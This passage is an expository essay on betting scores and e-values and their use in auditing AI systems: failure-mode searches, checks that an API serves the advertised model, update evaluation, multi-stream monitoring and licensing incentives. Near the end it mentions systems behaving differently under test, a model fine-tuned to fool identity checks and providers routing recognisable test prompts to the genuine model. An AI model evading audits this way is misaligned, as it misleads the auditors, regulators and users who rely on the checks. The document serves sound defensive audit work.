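and none of the terms is negative. The products $Q(y) = S(y)P(y)$ are therefore a probability distribution themselves, and $S = Q/P$. Skeptic is in effect betting on $Q$, even if Skeptic chose the payoff on a whim. It works the other way too, because for any distribution $Q$ the payoff $Q/P$ has an expected value of 1 under $P$.

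To bet on a failure rate of 3% against the claimed 1%, Skeptic buys a payoff of 0.03/0.01 = 3 for a failure and 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for a success. If Skeptic puts all the money from each trial into the next one, the factors multiply. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the score is

$$3^k \left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Seven failures in 200 trials give a score of about 43, so those results were about 43 times as probable at a failure rate of 3% as at 1%. If the claim is true, each factor has an expected value of 1 whatever happened before, and so does their product, the score. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 43 is then at most 1/43, or about 2.3%.

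### Checking the results early

For seven failures in 200 trials, the p-value (the probability of seven or more failures if the failure rate is 1%) is 0.43%. This assumes the tester chose 200 trials in advance and looked at the results only at the end. In practice people look earlier. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, of whom 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

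Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, and a tester calculates the p-value after every trial and stops as soon as it is 5% or less. The tester will stop if there is at least one failure in the first five trials, at least two in the first 35, or at least three in the first 82. Each of these has a probability of just under 5% (4.9% for the first), but the probability that at least one of them happens is more than 5%.

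| When the tester raises an alarm | Chance of a false alarm within 200 trials |
|---|---|
| p-value of 5% or less, checked once after 200 trials | 1.6% |
| p-value of 5% or less, checked after every trial | 14% |
| Betting score of 20 or more, checked after every trial | 1.8% |

(The first figure is below 5% because failures come in whole numbers. Five failures in 200 trials are not quite enough, and six are more than enough.)

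If the trials go on without limit, a tester who keeps checking the p-value is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". With the betting score, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%. The score can rise and fall many times, but Skeptic has to fund each new bet with money left from the earlier ones, whereas a tester who checks a p-value again gets another chance without staking anything.

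The score also allows testers to change their plans. Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, distinguishes *optional stopping*, in which the tester follows a stopping rule adopted at the outset, from *optional continuation*, in which somebody looks at the results and decides what to do next. A second team might see the score of 43, design an experiment that nobody had thought of before, and score 3 against the same claim. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of 129. This requires only that each bet was fair under the claim when Skeptic placed it, not a joint distribution for the two experiments.

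### Claims that allow many distributions

The developer actually claimed "at most 1%", which allows any rate from 0 to 1%. A bet against this claim must not be profitable on average under any of the distributions it allows. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of these distributions, a nonnegative payoff $S$ with a price of 1 is a valid test exactly when

$$\overline{E}(S) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(S) \le 1.$$

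The bet on 3% passes because its expected value at a failure rate of $p$ is $3p + 0.98(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ and reaches 1 at $p = 1\%$ (before rounding). The score of 43 therefore counts against the whole claim, not just a rate of exactly 1%. Ramdas and colleagues explain that betting against only the value at the edge of the range works for many one-sided claims, because it is also the best bet against the whole range.

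This condition is also a statement about Walley's desirable gambles. Whoever sells $S$ for 1 unit is left with the gamble $1 - S$, and

$$\underline{E}(1-S) = 1 - \overline{E}(S) \ge 0.$$

So $S$ is a valid test exactly when $1 - S$ is a gamble that the claimant should accept. (If the lower expectation is exactly 0, the gamble may be on the edge of the cone, and the claimant can ask for a tiny fee.) For the safety assessor's gamble (1, −49), $S$ is the earlier purchase of fifty tickets at 0.02 each, so somebody else can test the assessor's belief with the same bet that revealed it. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) applies the same link to a forecaster who announces an interval of probabilities, and uses the interval's upper expectation to describe the gambles available to Skeptic.

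The condition also makes vague claims harder to test, because the larger the set $\mathcal{M}$, the fewer payoffs are valid tests. If the developer's claim allows every distribution, the upper expectation of $S$ is its largest payoff, so no valid test can return more than it cost, and no one can discredit the claim by betting against it.

Sometimes no single distribution at the edge of the claim is enough to test it. Suppose the developer says that an update has not changed the failure rate, but doesn't say what the rate is. Skeptic bets that the old version fails on 1% of tasks and the new one on 5%. In 100 trials of each, the old version fails once and the new one eight times. Skeptic can play a separate game against every possible common rate and report only the lowest score. The score is lowest against the common rate that fits the data best, which is 9/200, or 4.5%. That score is about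 11, and Skeptic can fairly report it because every other common rate gives a higher one.

A running score of this kind is an *e-process*. Its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the claim allows, no matter when the tester stops. The bet on 3% also produces an e-process, because all its games reduce to the one against 1%.

### Evidence that a system is safe

Suppose the developer runs 20 trials, sees no failures, and reports that the claim of "at most 1%" has passed a betting test. The score is $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67, so Skeptic has lost money. But a system that fails on 3% of tasks has a 54% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. Shafer warns against reading a low score as support for the claim, because Skeptic may just have made a poor bet. The low score favours the claim only over the alternative that Skeptic bet on.

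Anyone who wants evidence of safety should bet against the opposite claim, that the failure rate is at least 1%. Suppose the assessor bets on 0.1%. Each success then multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. The payoff is worth most when failures are rare, so its expected value is again largest at the edge of the claim, where it is exactly 1. To reach a score of 20 without a failure, the assessor needs

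$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.999/0.99)} \approx 331.03,$$

or 332 trials. In a conventional test at the 5% level, the number of trials is fixed in advance and the system passes if it never fails. That takes 299 trials, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is at most 5%.

The conventional test is equivalent to betting on a failure rate of exactly zero. Each success then multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so it also reaches 20 after 299 trials, but one failure loses all of it. With the bet on 0.1%, the assessor keeps a tenth of the money after a failure and can continue testing. If there is one failure, the money reaches 20 after 586 successes. An assessor who planned from the start to allow one failure would need only 473 trials, but one who planned for 299 can't switch to the longer test after seeing the failure.

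If a system's true rate is close to 1%, the trials may never produce a high score against either "at most 1%" or "at least 1%". In that case, testers should report that the trials did not settle the matter.

### How to choose the bet

The usual advice is to choose the bet that makes money grow fastest if the alternative is true. Since scores multiply, their logarithms add up, and over many trials the average logarithm determines the growth. Suppose the claim puts the failure rate at $p_0$ and the true rate is $q$. No bet has a higher expected logarithm than the likelihood ratio of $q$ against $p_0$, which gives

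$$q \ln\frac{q}{p_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}$$

per trial. J. L. Kelly made the case for this rule in 1956. Maximising expected money would be a disaster here. If the true rate is 3%, the bet with the highest expected value pays 100 for a failure and nothing for a success. It triples the money on average, but leaves Skeptic with nothing after the first success.

For a bet on 3% against 1%, the formula gives 0.0132 per trial. Over 200 trials, that gives a typical score of $e^{2.63}$, or about 14, which Shafer calls the *implied target*. He wants researchers to publish it along with the bet. For the developer's 20 trials, the implied target is only 1.3, so a reader could have seen beforehand that the test was too short to discredit the claim.

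The growth of the bettor's money depends on a reasonable guess at the failure rate. The table shows what different bets against the claim "at most 1%" would have returned on the same seven failures in 200 trials.

| Bet | Score |
|---|---|
| On 1.5% | 6.4 |
| On 3% | 43 |
| On 5% | 27 |
| On 10% | 0.10 |
| A quarter of the money on each | 19 |

The bet on a 10% failure rate loses nine tenths of the money, even though the data count against the developer's claim. Seven failures are more than we would expect at a rate of 1%, but far fewer than we would expect at 10%.

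Skeptic can limit losses by splitting the capital among several bets before the trials begin, which statisticians call the *method of mixtures*. In the published discussion of Shafer's paper, the statistician Philip Dawid asked whether a tester with no particular alternative in mind could place many bets and report the best result with some adjustment. Shafer replied that averaging is easier and usually better, because any weighted average of bets is itself a bet.

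Skeptic can also adapt the bets to the results. In the *plug-in method*, Skeptic estimates the failure rate from the trials so far and bets on that estimate in the next trial. Any estimate is allowed as long as it uses only earlier results and the bet remains valid. To keep a bet against "at most 1%" valid, Skeptic must never bet on a rate below 1%, because such a bet would make money from a system that hardly ever fails. Against "at least 1%", the estimate could be exactly zero until the first failure, and Skeptic would then lose all the capital. Ramdas and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing the estimate slightly, for example by adding half a failure to the count.

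A poor guess can also make a safe system look unproven. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, well below the 1% limit. The bet on 0.1% loses money over time, because failures are five times as common as guessed. It would break even at a true rate of about 0.39%. Betting on 0.5% would work, but the score would typically take about 1,900 trials to reach 20.

Judith ter Schure, who works on applied statistics, suggested in the same discussion that testers should bet on the effects they are least willing to miss rather than the effects they think most likely. That seems right for safety. If a failure rate of 3% would be intolerable, the assessor should bet on 3% even if 1.5% is more plausible.

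### Is the test weaker than an ordinary one?

If the number of trials is fixed, a betting test is somewhat less likely than a conventional test to discredit a false safety claim. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 1%, but the true rate is 3%. A p-value calculated once after 200 trials has a 56% chance of discrediting the claim, while the betting score has a 52% chance of reaching 20 by then. In about two thirds of the cases where the score reaches 20, it does so within the first 127 trials, so the assessor could stop early and perhaps spare some users the failures. Ramdas and colleagues say this pattern is typical. The best conventional test is more powerful when the number of trials is fixed, but a tester who stops at the first sufficient betting score needs about as many trials on average, or even fewer.

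The disadvantage of betting is larger when the aim is to estimate a rate. Testing every possible rate this way and keeping those that have not been discredited gives a range that is valid whenever the testing stops. Such ranges tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary confidence intervals. The safety test does slightly better. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bet on 0.1% discredits all rates above about 0.4%, compared with a conventional limit of 0.3%.

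Ryan Martin, another participant in the discussion, questioned whether it is worth giving up any efficiency, since p-values are sound if people interpret them correctly. This is a good objection for a single test with a fixed plan. It is weaker when a developer monitors a system continuously, because an ordinary p-value is then no longer valid.

The two scales are easy to confuse. A p-value of 5% does not correspond to a score of 20, because the tester did not know the result in advance and could not have placed the bet that would have paid 20. Shafer converts a p-value $p$ into a score with the rule

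$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}} - 1,$$

which turns 5% into 3.5 and 1% into 9. He admits that the choice of rule is arbitrary, and Sander Greenland called this one unnatural. By this rule, the p-value of 0.43% for seven failures is worth about 14, less than the 43 from the bet on 3%. The conversion has to allow for all possible alternatives, while the bet was a good guess at one of them.

### Bayes factors

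A *Bayes factor* also compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If a hypothesis allows several distributions, the Bayes factor averages the data's probability over them, weighted by a prior. When the claim under test is a single distribution, a Bayes factor against it is a betting score. For instance, the mixture of four bets above is a Bayes factor against a rate of exactly 1%, with a prior probability of 1/4 on each of the four alternatives.

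The difference appears when the claim covers a range of failure rates. Suppose a Bayesian splits the prior for "at most 1%" equally between rates of 0.01% and 1%. Seven failures in 200 trials are practically impossible at 0.01%, so the average probability of the data under the claim is half of what it is at 1%. This raises the Bayes factor in favour of 3% from 43 to 85. If the true rate is 1%, the expected value of this Bayes factor approaches 2 as the trials continue, which breaks the rule for a valid test. The guarantee holds only on average over the prior, and a developer whose system has a rate of 1% could reasonably object. Putting the claim's whole prior on 1% removes the problem, and Peter Grünwald and colleagues have shown how to find suitable priors for other claims.

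Neither a betting score nor a Bayes factor is the probability that the claim is false. If an assessor's prior odds were 100 to 1 in favour of a 1% rate over a 3% rate, a score of 43 would reduce them to about 2.3 to 1, still in the developer's favour. A Bayesian with a credible prior needs no special protection against early looks at the data. But the betting score's false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on anybody's prior, which is useful when the developer and the assessor disagree about the prior.

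### Where to set the threshold

The threshold of 20 is the reciprocal of the conventional 5% significance level. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 deserves attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive, but these are also conventions. Ramdas and colleagues prefer to report the score as a measure of evidence, without any threshold, which leaves whoever has to act on it to decide how high a score is enough.

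A regulator can at least tie the threshold to the chance of wrongly clearing a system. If the regulator clears a system only when the score against "at least 1%" reaches 20, a system with such a failure rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared. If the regulator will accept only a 1% chance, the score has to reach 100, which takes 509 clean trials instead of 332. The score doesn't measure how the harm of a wrong clearance compares with that of a needless delay.

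Harry Crane objected that a scientist loses nothing on imaginary bets, even if society acts on a false result and suffers for it. Shafer replied that he is "betting merely to make a point". The mathematics is the same for real and imaginary bets, but a developer who risks only play money has little reason to state an honest limit. Shafer proposed betting scores mainly because he thought people would understand them better than p-values, and participants also asked for experiments to test this.

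### What the guarantee requires

Multiplying the scores is valid if, on each trial, the probability of failure given everything that happened before is within the claimed range. The trials need not be independent, and the failure rate may drift within that range. A tester may also choose harder tasks after seeing earlier results, if the claim covers those tasks.

Claims about an average rate need more care because failures can be concentrated in rare, long bad spells, which also caused problems for conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose a system fails in 2% of trials, and all the failures come in such spells. A run of 332 consecutive trials will probably miss them, and the score against the claim that the failure rate is at least 1% will then reach 20, even though the claim is true. The trials have to be drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers, which here include different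 times as well as different tasks.

Failures also have to be recorded correctly. If a monitor misses failures, a test against "at most 1%" is less likely to raise an alarm, but a high score is still good evidence against the claim. In a test against "at least 1%", missed failures can make a dangerous system look safe. An assessor who can show that the monitor catches at least half of all failures, whatever happened in earlier trials, can allow for this by testing whether the recorded rate is at least 0.5%. With a bet on a recorded rate of 0.05%, rejecting that claim takes 664 clean trials. The assessor must also define failure before seeing the results, because changing the definition afterwards would in effect change the bet.

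Finally, the score must include all the money bet. Someone who bets 1 unit against each of 20 separate safety claims, loses 19 of the bets and collects 20 units on the last has a total score of 20/20, or 1. Ramdas and colleagues call reporting only the winning bet *e-hacking*. Two teams that bet on the same 200 trials also can't multiply their scores, because the second bet is no longer fair once the results are known. They can average the scores if they agreed to do so beforehand.

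Shafer adds that Skeptic may not bring in fresh money after a loss, and must report the final capital, not the highest capital reached. If the assessor with a score of 43 continues and sees 100 more successes, the score drops to 5.5, and the assessor must report 5.5 as the evidence. A rule announced in advance, such as raising an alarm as soon as the score reaches 20, still has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the score does afterwards.

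## Betting tests in audits of AI systems

Auditors looking for an AI system's weak spots usually choose prompts as they go instead of drawing them at random. They try a few, notice that one kind of answer looks poor, try more prompts that call for it, and stop when the pattern seems clear. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that practitioners often check only 10 to 50 cases this way. A betting score stays valid during such a search, but the auditor first has to state which claim the bets are against. The auditor can't estimate the system's average accuracy from prompts picked because they looked difficult.

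### Two claims to bet against

Zhou and colleagues use a pair of null hypotheses. Let $V(S)$ be the system's accuracy on a group $S$ of inputs, $q$ the lowest acceptable accuracy, and $\epsilon$ the smallest share of all inputs that a group needs in order to count. The *model's null* is that no group of that size performs below the threshold:

$$V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with a share of at least } \epsilon.$$

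A group that breaks this rule is a *failure mode*. In each round $t$ the auditor picks a group $S_t$, draws a random input from it and grades the answer. The *auditor's null* is that this strategy will settle on failure modes within a budget of $m$ rounds:

$$\text{for some } \tau \le m, \quad V(S_t) < q \text{ for every } t \ge \tau.$$

The bet against the model's null works like the earlier bets on a failure rate. Suppose $q$ is 85% and the auditor suspects that a group's accuracy is only 60%. A wrong answer then multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and a right one by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If every group is at least 85% accurate, this bet isn't profitable on average, whichever groups the auditor picks.

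The bet against the auditor's null hypothesis instead gains from right answers, and it starts only in round $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier is pointless. An auditor who has found nothing before round $m$ may still find a failure mode in that round, and we can't use the earlier results to tell this auditor apart from one who will never find any.

The audit ends when either score reaches 20. The auditor concludes that the system has a failure mode if the first score reaches 20, and passes the system in this audit if the second does. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because nobody can find a failure mode that doesn't exist. The auditor can therefore run both bets at the 5% level with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection overall.

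### What a pass means

Both nulls can be false, however. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time on nine tenths of its inputs and 50% of the time on the rest, and the auditor samples from all inputs. The average accuracy is about 92%, so the bet against the auditor's null typically succeeds after about 120 graded answers, and the system passes despite having a failure mode.

To rule this out, the auditor's strategy must be *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the accuracy of the groups the auditor picks converges to a value below $q$. Zhou and colleagues prove that under this condition the two nulls become complements as the budget $m$ grows without limit, so in that limit a pass means the system has no failure mode. Some learning methods that keep exploring satisfy the condition. But the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds this takes, and a real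 audit has a finite budget. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming overall robustness when the auditor is weak, and a developer who needs a pass to get a licence has a reason to prefer a weak auditor.

The model's null is also stricter than it looks, because any set of inputs counts as a group. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the inputs it gets wrong form a group. With $\epsilon$ at 5% and $q$ at 85%, this null then holds only if the system is wrong on at most 0.75% of all inputs (5% × 15%). A system that is wrong on 3% of inputs violates it, even if its errors have no pattern that an auditor could learn in a reasonable time.

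### How many observations does it take?

Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers 448 difficult science questions. They kept its accuracy at 85% or more in biology and physics but lowered it in chemistry, to 25–40% in the worst version and 60–77% in the mildest. An audit could use up to 250 answers. The adaptive auditor had no access to the subject labels. It retrained a small neural network after every graded answer to predict which other questions the system would get wrong.

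An "oracle" auditor, who knew where the failures were, could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 observations. This roughly matches a direct calculation: if a group's accuracy is 60% and the auditor bets on exactly that figure, the score typically reaches 20 after about 16 answers. At 75% accuracy, it takes about 89. So an audit with 20 observations can be conclusive, but only if the auditor already knows where to look and the failures there are frequent.

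The adaptive auditor started without this knowledge but found failure modes far more often than auditors with fixed plans. It did best when it re-estimated the failure rate during the audit and split its money over many possible starting rounds to allow for the time it needed to learn. None of the methods reported a failure mode when the system had none. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that did have one. Those verdicts correctly reported what the audits had found, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the systems were sound.

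Passing a system takes longer than failing one. The budget $m$ was 40, and a right answer can multiply the money by at most 1/0.85, so even a perfect system can't pass before the 58th answer. A system with 94% accuracy typically needs about 76 answers to pass, counting from round 40.

In a more realistic test, the auditor examined a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With $q$ at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate its sampling on the weak categories (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84).

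The failing groups in both tests were large. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and 11 of the 28 categories were below the threshold. A test on bird photographs came closest to having a small failure mode, with 18 of 200 species having the lowest accuracy, and its trends were similar. Adaptive questioning doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used betting to estimate a model's average accuracy and found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat their adaptive rules.

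### Is the advertised model answering?

Many customers use a language model through an interface that returns only text, so the provider could secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite measurements in which about 46% of the interfaces tested failed an identity check. One that advertised GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of the small model GLM-4-9B.

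In November 2026, Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, designed a betting test for this problem. The auditor needs a local copy of the advertised model. For each query, the auditor sends a prompt to the interface, receives a reply $x$, and generates eight replies $y_1, \dots, y_8$ to the same prompt with the local copy. A scoring function $T$, fixed before the reply arrives, gives higher values to replies that look less like the advertised model's. The bet multiplies the money by

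$$\frac{9\,T(x)}{T(x) + T(y_1) + \dots + T(y_8)}.$$

If the interface serves the advertised model, $x$ is one of nine interchangeable replies, and its expected share of the total score is 1/9. The bet then has an expected value of exactly 1 for any $T$. A poor choice of $T$ makes the test slow but doesn't cause false alarms.

The advertised model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the substitutes were coarser, compressed versions of it and a smaller model. The prompts asked for random output, such as eight digits or a colour, because models differ in which outputs they tend to produce in response to such requests. In some scenarios the substitute answered 30% of all queries, and in others it answered half of the colour and number queries and no others. Choosing each prompt based on how well bets on the different prompts had done so far cut the number of queries by up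 to 61%. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs, which is within simulation error of the intended 5%. When the local copy answered a random prompt instead of the one sent to the interface, every run ended in a false alarm.

### A test tuned to the wrong substitute

Bortolato also compared scoring functions that learn during the audit with one trained beforehand to recognise a particular substitute, the advertised model compressed to 4 bits per weight. With adaptive prompts, the pretrained function needed the fewest queries in all five substitution scenarios, 23 to 50 compared with 36 to 218 for the functions that learned during the audit.

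In another scenario, the interface ran the advertised model but returned its likeliest answers more often, so the most common colour rose from 23% to 44% of replies. The trained function never raised an alarm. A second method assumed the same substitute and estimated its share of the queries. It estimated a share of zero and stopped betting. The functions that learned during the audit detected the change in every run, after 78 to 130 queries.

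More data would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose the expected substitute names that colour only 10% of the time. The bet pays 0.10/0.23, or about 0.43, when the colour appears and 0.90/0.77, or about 1.17, when it doesn't. If the colour appears in 44% of replies, the bet returns only about 85% of the stake on average. The interface has changed a great deal, but the auditor keeps losing money because the colour has become more common and the bet gains on average only if it becomes rarer.

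Splitting the money between the trained function and one that learns remedies this. The split gave an alarm after 95 queries in this scenario, and in the other five it took at most 16 more queries than the faster of the two functions alone.

An alarm doesn't prove fraud. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers offering the same model, and their audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of real differences in numerical precision and software. (Their method, which is not a betting test, uses a pilot study to fix the number of queries in advance.) An auditor can conclude only that the replies differ from those of the reference copy, and someone still has to find out why.

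### Accepting an update with few labelled answers

A developer who updates a model needs to know whether its accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed about the same. Human grading is expensive, and a language model judge is cheap but makes mistakes. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use the judge on every prompt and human labels on a few.

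For each prompt, let $Y$ be 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of $Y$ is the change in accuracy. The update counts as improved if this average is above a tolerance $\delta$, worsened if it is below $-\delta$, and negligible in between. The judge predicts a value $m(x)$ for every prompt, with an average of $\mu$. The method then draws a prompt $X$ for human labelling, with a probability $r(X)$ times that under uniform sampling, and calculates

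$$Z = \mu + \frac{Y - m(X)}{r(X)}.$$

The expected value of $Z$ is the true change in accuracy, because the second term corrects the judge's errors on average. Four bets on $Z$, each with a threshold of $2/\alpha$, keep the probability of a wrong decision at or below $\alpha$. At the 5% level, the threshold is 40.

The hard part is choosing $r$. A common rule, Neyman allocation, concentrates the labels on prompts where the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge is almost certain that only the new version is right, with $m(x) = 0.985$, and $r(x)$ is 0.1. If a human then finds that only the old version is right, $Z$ drops to $\mu - 19.85$. The auditor must keep every bet tiny to be safe from bankruptcy, even if no such label ever turns up. Zhou, Xie and Liu therefore label each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

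In the hardest simulated case, with 3,000 prompts, the new method needed 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84.1% accurate and 518 with one that was 99.9% accurate. Neyman allocation needed more labels as the judge improved, from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%. On real updates of language models, tested with the question set MMLU-Pro and with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as the new method, and uniform sampling without a judge needed 5.4 times as many.

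The method made one wrong decision in 5,000 simulated runs in which the true change was exactly at the tolerance, where mistakes are most likely. This is limited evidence of its reliability, because in most of those runs it labelled every relevant prompt, which revealed the answer. When the judge's probabilities were distorted in eight ways, all the methods together made only 11 wrong decisions in 384,000 runs. An overconfident judge roughly doubled the number of labels needed, unless the method recalibrated the judge during the run.

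### Watching many streams at once

A hospital might use one diagnostic model on X-rays, mammograms and several other kinds of image, and want an alarm if the model goes wrong on any of them. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) test the claim that the average error is zero in every stream of results. They run a separate bet on each stream and ask how to combine the scores.

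Averaging the scores from many streams is better for detecting a large fault in one stream, while multiplying them is better for detecting small faults in many. For example, an audit might track 250 streams, each with a starting score of 1, and raise an alarm when the combined score reaches 100. If one stream's score rises to 30,000 and each of the others falls by 5%, the average is about 121 and the product is about 0.09, so only averaging raises the alarm. If 187 scores rise by 5% and the other 63 fall by 2%, the average is about 1.03 and the product is about 2,600, so only multiplying raises it.

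Bharti and colleagues recommend putting half the money on the product rule and half on the averaging rule. In their simulations with 250 streams, the product rule raised no alarm within 1,000 steps when only a few streams were faulty, while the half-and-half rule was about as fast as averaging. When 75% were faulty, the product and half-and-half rules both raised an alarm within about 50 steps, sooner than averaging. A test of a medical-image model on ten groups of images showed the same pattern. The model was noticeably biased on eight groups, and the product and half-and-half rules detected this first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, averaging was faster than the product rule, and the half-and-half rule nearly matched averaging.

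Multiplying bets across streams requires the streams to be independent at each step, given the past, while averaging them does not. If a single software fault or an unusual day affects several streams together, the product of fair bets can have an expected value above 1, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these audits rely on the betting score's guarantee against false alarms, which holds only if the inputs come from the groups the auditor names and the grades are right.

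Auditors often have to write the prompts themselves because the system has no users yet. Zhou and colleagues point out that the results of such an audit reflect the prompt generator's mix of prompts, which may not match real use. A failure mode found this way may occur in real use at a rate below $\epsilon$, and a pass applies only to that mix. Bortolato's test likewise can't detect a difference on prompts that the auditor never sends.

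Like the faulty monitor discussed earlier, a grader who misses errors can let a poor system pass, and one who is too strict can make a sound system fail. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the grader rejects a tenth of its right answers. The recorded accuracy is then 81%, below a threshold of 85%. Human labels protect the update test from the AI judge's errors, but the test does not correct errors in the human labels. Replacing the human graders with the judge would be risky. Zhou, Xie and Liu cite a finding by Chen, Zhu and Zheng that a judge can overstate an update's gain if it shares the biases of the signal used to develop the update.

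Rare failures are a problem even when the grading is perfect. A system that always fails on 0.7% of inputs and never elsewhere satisfies the model's null at the settings used in the science test, however serious those failures are. Rejecting a failure rate of 0.1% takes at least about 3,000 failure-free random trials, compared with 299 for a rate of 1%. Searching for weak spots can be much quicker, but the auditor needs some clue about where they are. If a dangerous group makes up one in a thousand inputs, 250 random prompts have a 78% chance of missing it.

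A system may also behave differently when somebody tests it. The mathematics covers only the behaviour that the auditor sampled, so extending the result to ordinary use assumes that the system behaves the same way there. Zhang and colleagues cite Zhang, Li and Wang, who showed that a weaker model can be fine-tuned to deceive identity checks. More simply, a provider could send every request for random digits to the genuine model. In these cases, only an alarm would still be informative. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but the audit would probably take longer, because requests for random output are better at revealing small differences between models.

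## Which safety requirements a licensing scheme can enforce

Every test passes some bad systems by chance, so a provider may find it worthwhile to submit one. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) worked this out for drug trials in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. Suppose a trial costs \$10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth \$100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose \$5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth \$1 billion, it expects to gain \$40 million. If companies then submit 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs have an 80% chance of approval, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

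Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which requirements a regulator can enforce by making bad systems unprofitable. The provider knows its system, but the regulator sees only test results. Before the test, the provider pays a fee $C$ and picks a licence from a menu. A licence $\pi$ gives, for each possible result, the most that the provider may then earn, up to a market cap $R$. The provider's *evidence distribution* consists of the probabilities of the various results for its system. The scheme has two goals:

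- *Obedience*: if $P$ is non-compliant, $E_P(\pi) \le C$ for every licence on the menu.
- *Feasibility*: if $Q$ is compliant, $E_Q(\pi) > C$ for at least one licence.

Suppose the rule requires a failure rate below 1%, the test is a single task and the fee is 100. A licence that pays 101.01 for a success and nothing for a failure meets both goals. A provider with a failure rate of 1% expects to break even, while one with a rate of 0.5% expects to receive about 100.5, a profit of half a percent. Feasibility requires no more than that, so a provider with other costs might still choose not to apply. Longer tests allow larger profits.

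### The theorem and its proof

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both goals exactly when the non-compliant evidence distributions form a credal set (closed and convex).

The condition is necessary because the distributions that any menu deters form a closed, convex set. A single licence deters the distributions with $E_P(\pi) \le C$. Expected value is linear in the distribution, so these distributions fill one side of a flat surface, including the surface itself. The whole menu deters only the distributions that every licence on it deters, and these always form a closed, convex set. A menu that meets both goals deters exactly the non-compliant distributions, so they must form a closed, convex set.

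The other direction separates a point from a convex set, as the proof of the envelope theorem did. Suppose the non-compliant set is closed and convex, and $Q$ is outside it. Then there is a bounded function $h$ of the test result whose expected value under $Q$ is above $\mu_0$, its largest expected value over the set. The licence

$$\pi = C + \alpha\,(h - \mu_0)$$

pays non-compliant providers at most $C$ on average and pays $Q$ more than $C$. Choosing a small enough $\alpha > 0$ keeps the payments between 0 and $R$. The menu needs one such licence for each compliant distribution. In the single-task example, $h$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\mu_0$ is 0.99 and $\alpha$ is 101.01.

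The geometry is older than AI regulation. Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, cite a 1955 theorem by Charles Kraft, which says that a test can tell two sets of distributions apart by a given margin only if their convex hulls are at least that far apart. (The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it.)

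### Two bad models that pass together

Suppose a rule covers two kinds of harmful answer, and a provider fails if either kind makes up 2% or more of its answers.

| System | First kind | Second kind | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 3% | 0% | No |
| Model H | 0% | 3% | No |
| G or H at random for each request | 1.5% | 1.5% | Yes |

The provider has improved neither model, and users still get a harmful answer 3% of the time. If the test is a single answer, the mixture's expected payment under any licence is the average of the expected payments for G and H. A licence that makes the mixture profitable must therefore make G or H profitable too. The regulator can keep out both G and H only by also keeping out the mixture and any provider whose single model produces 1.5% of each kind of harmful answer.

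Checklists are often unenforceable. A provider fails a checklist by missing any one item, so the failing providers form a union of sets, one for each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. A requirement of minimum accuracy for every group of users is one such checklist. By contrast, a limit on the total share of harmful answers is enforceable. For requirements that set a minimum score on a metric, Singh and colleagues show that every threshold is enforceable exactly when the metric satisfies a continuity condition and no mixture of systems scores higher than the best system in it.

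A regulator can also forbid the whole convex hull. Here the hull contains every system with a total of 2% or more, so forbidding it rules out half of the area that the original rule allowed. The share it rules out grows as the list of harms gets longer. With ten kinds of harm, a provider with 0.3% of each is far below every limit but has a total of 3%, so it can no longer expect a profit.

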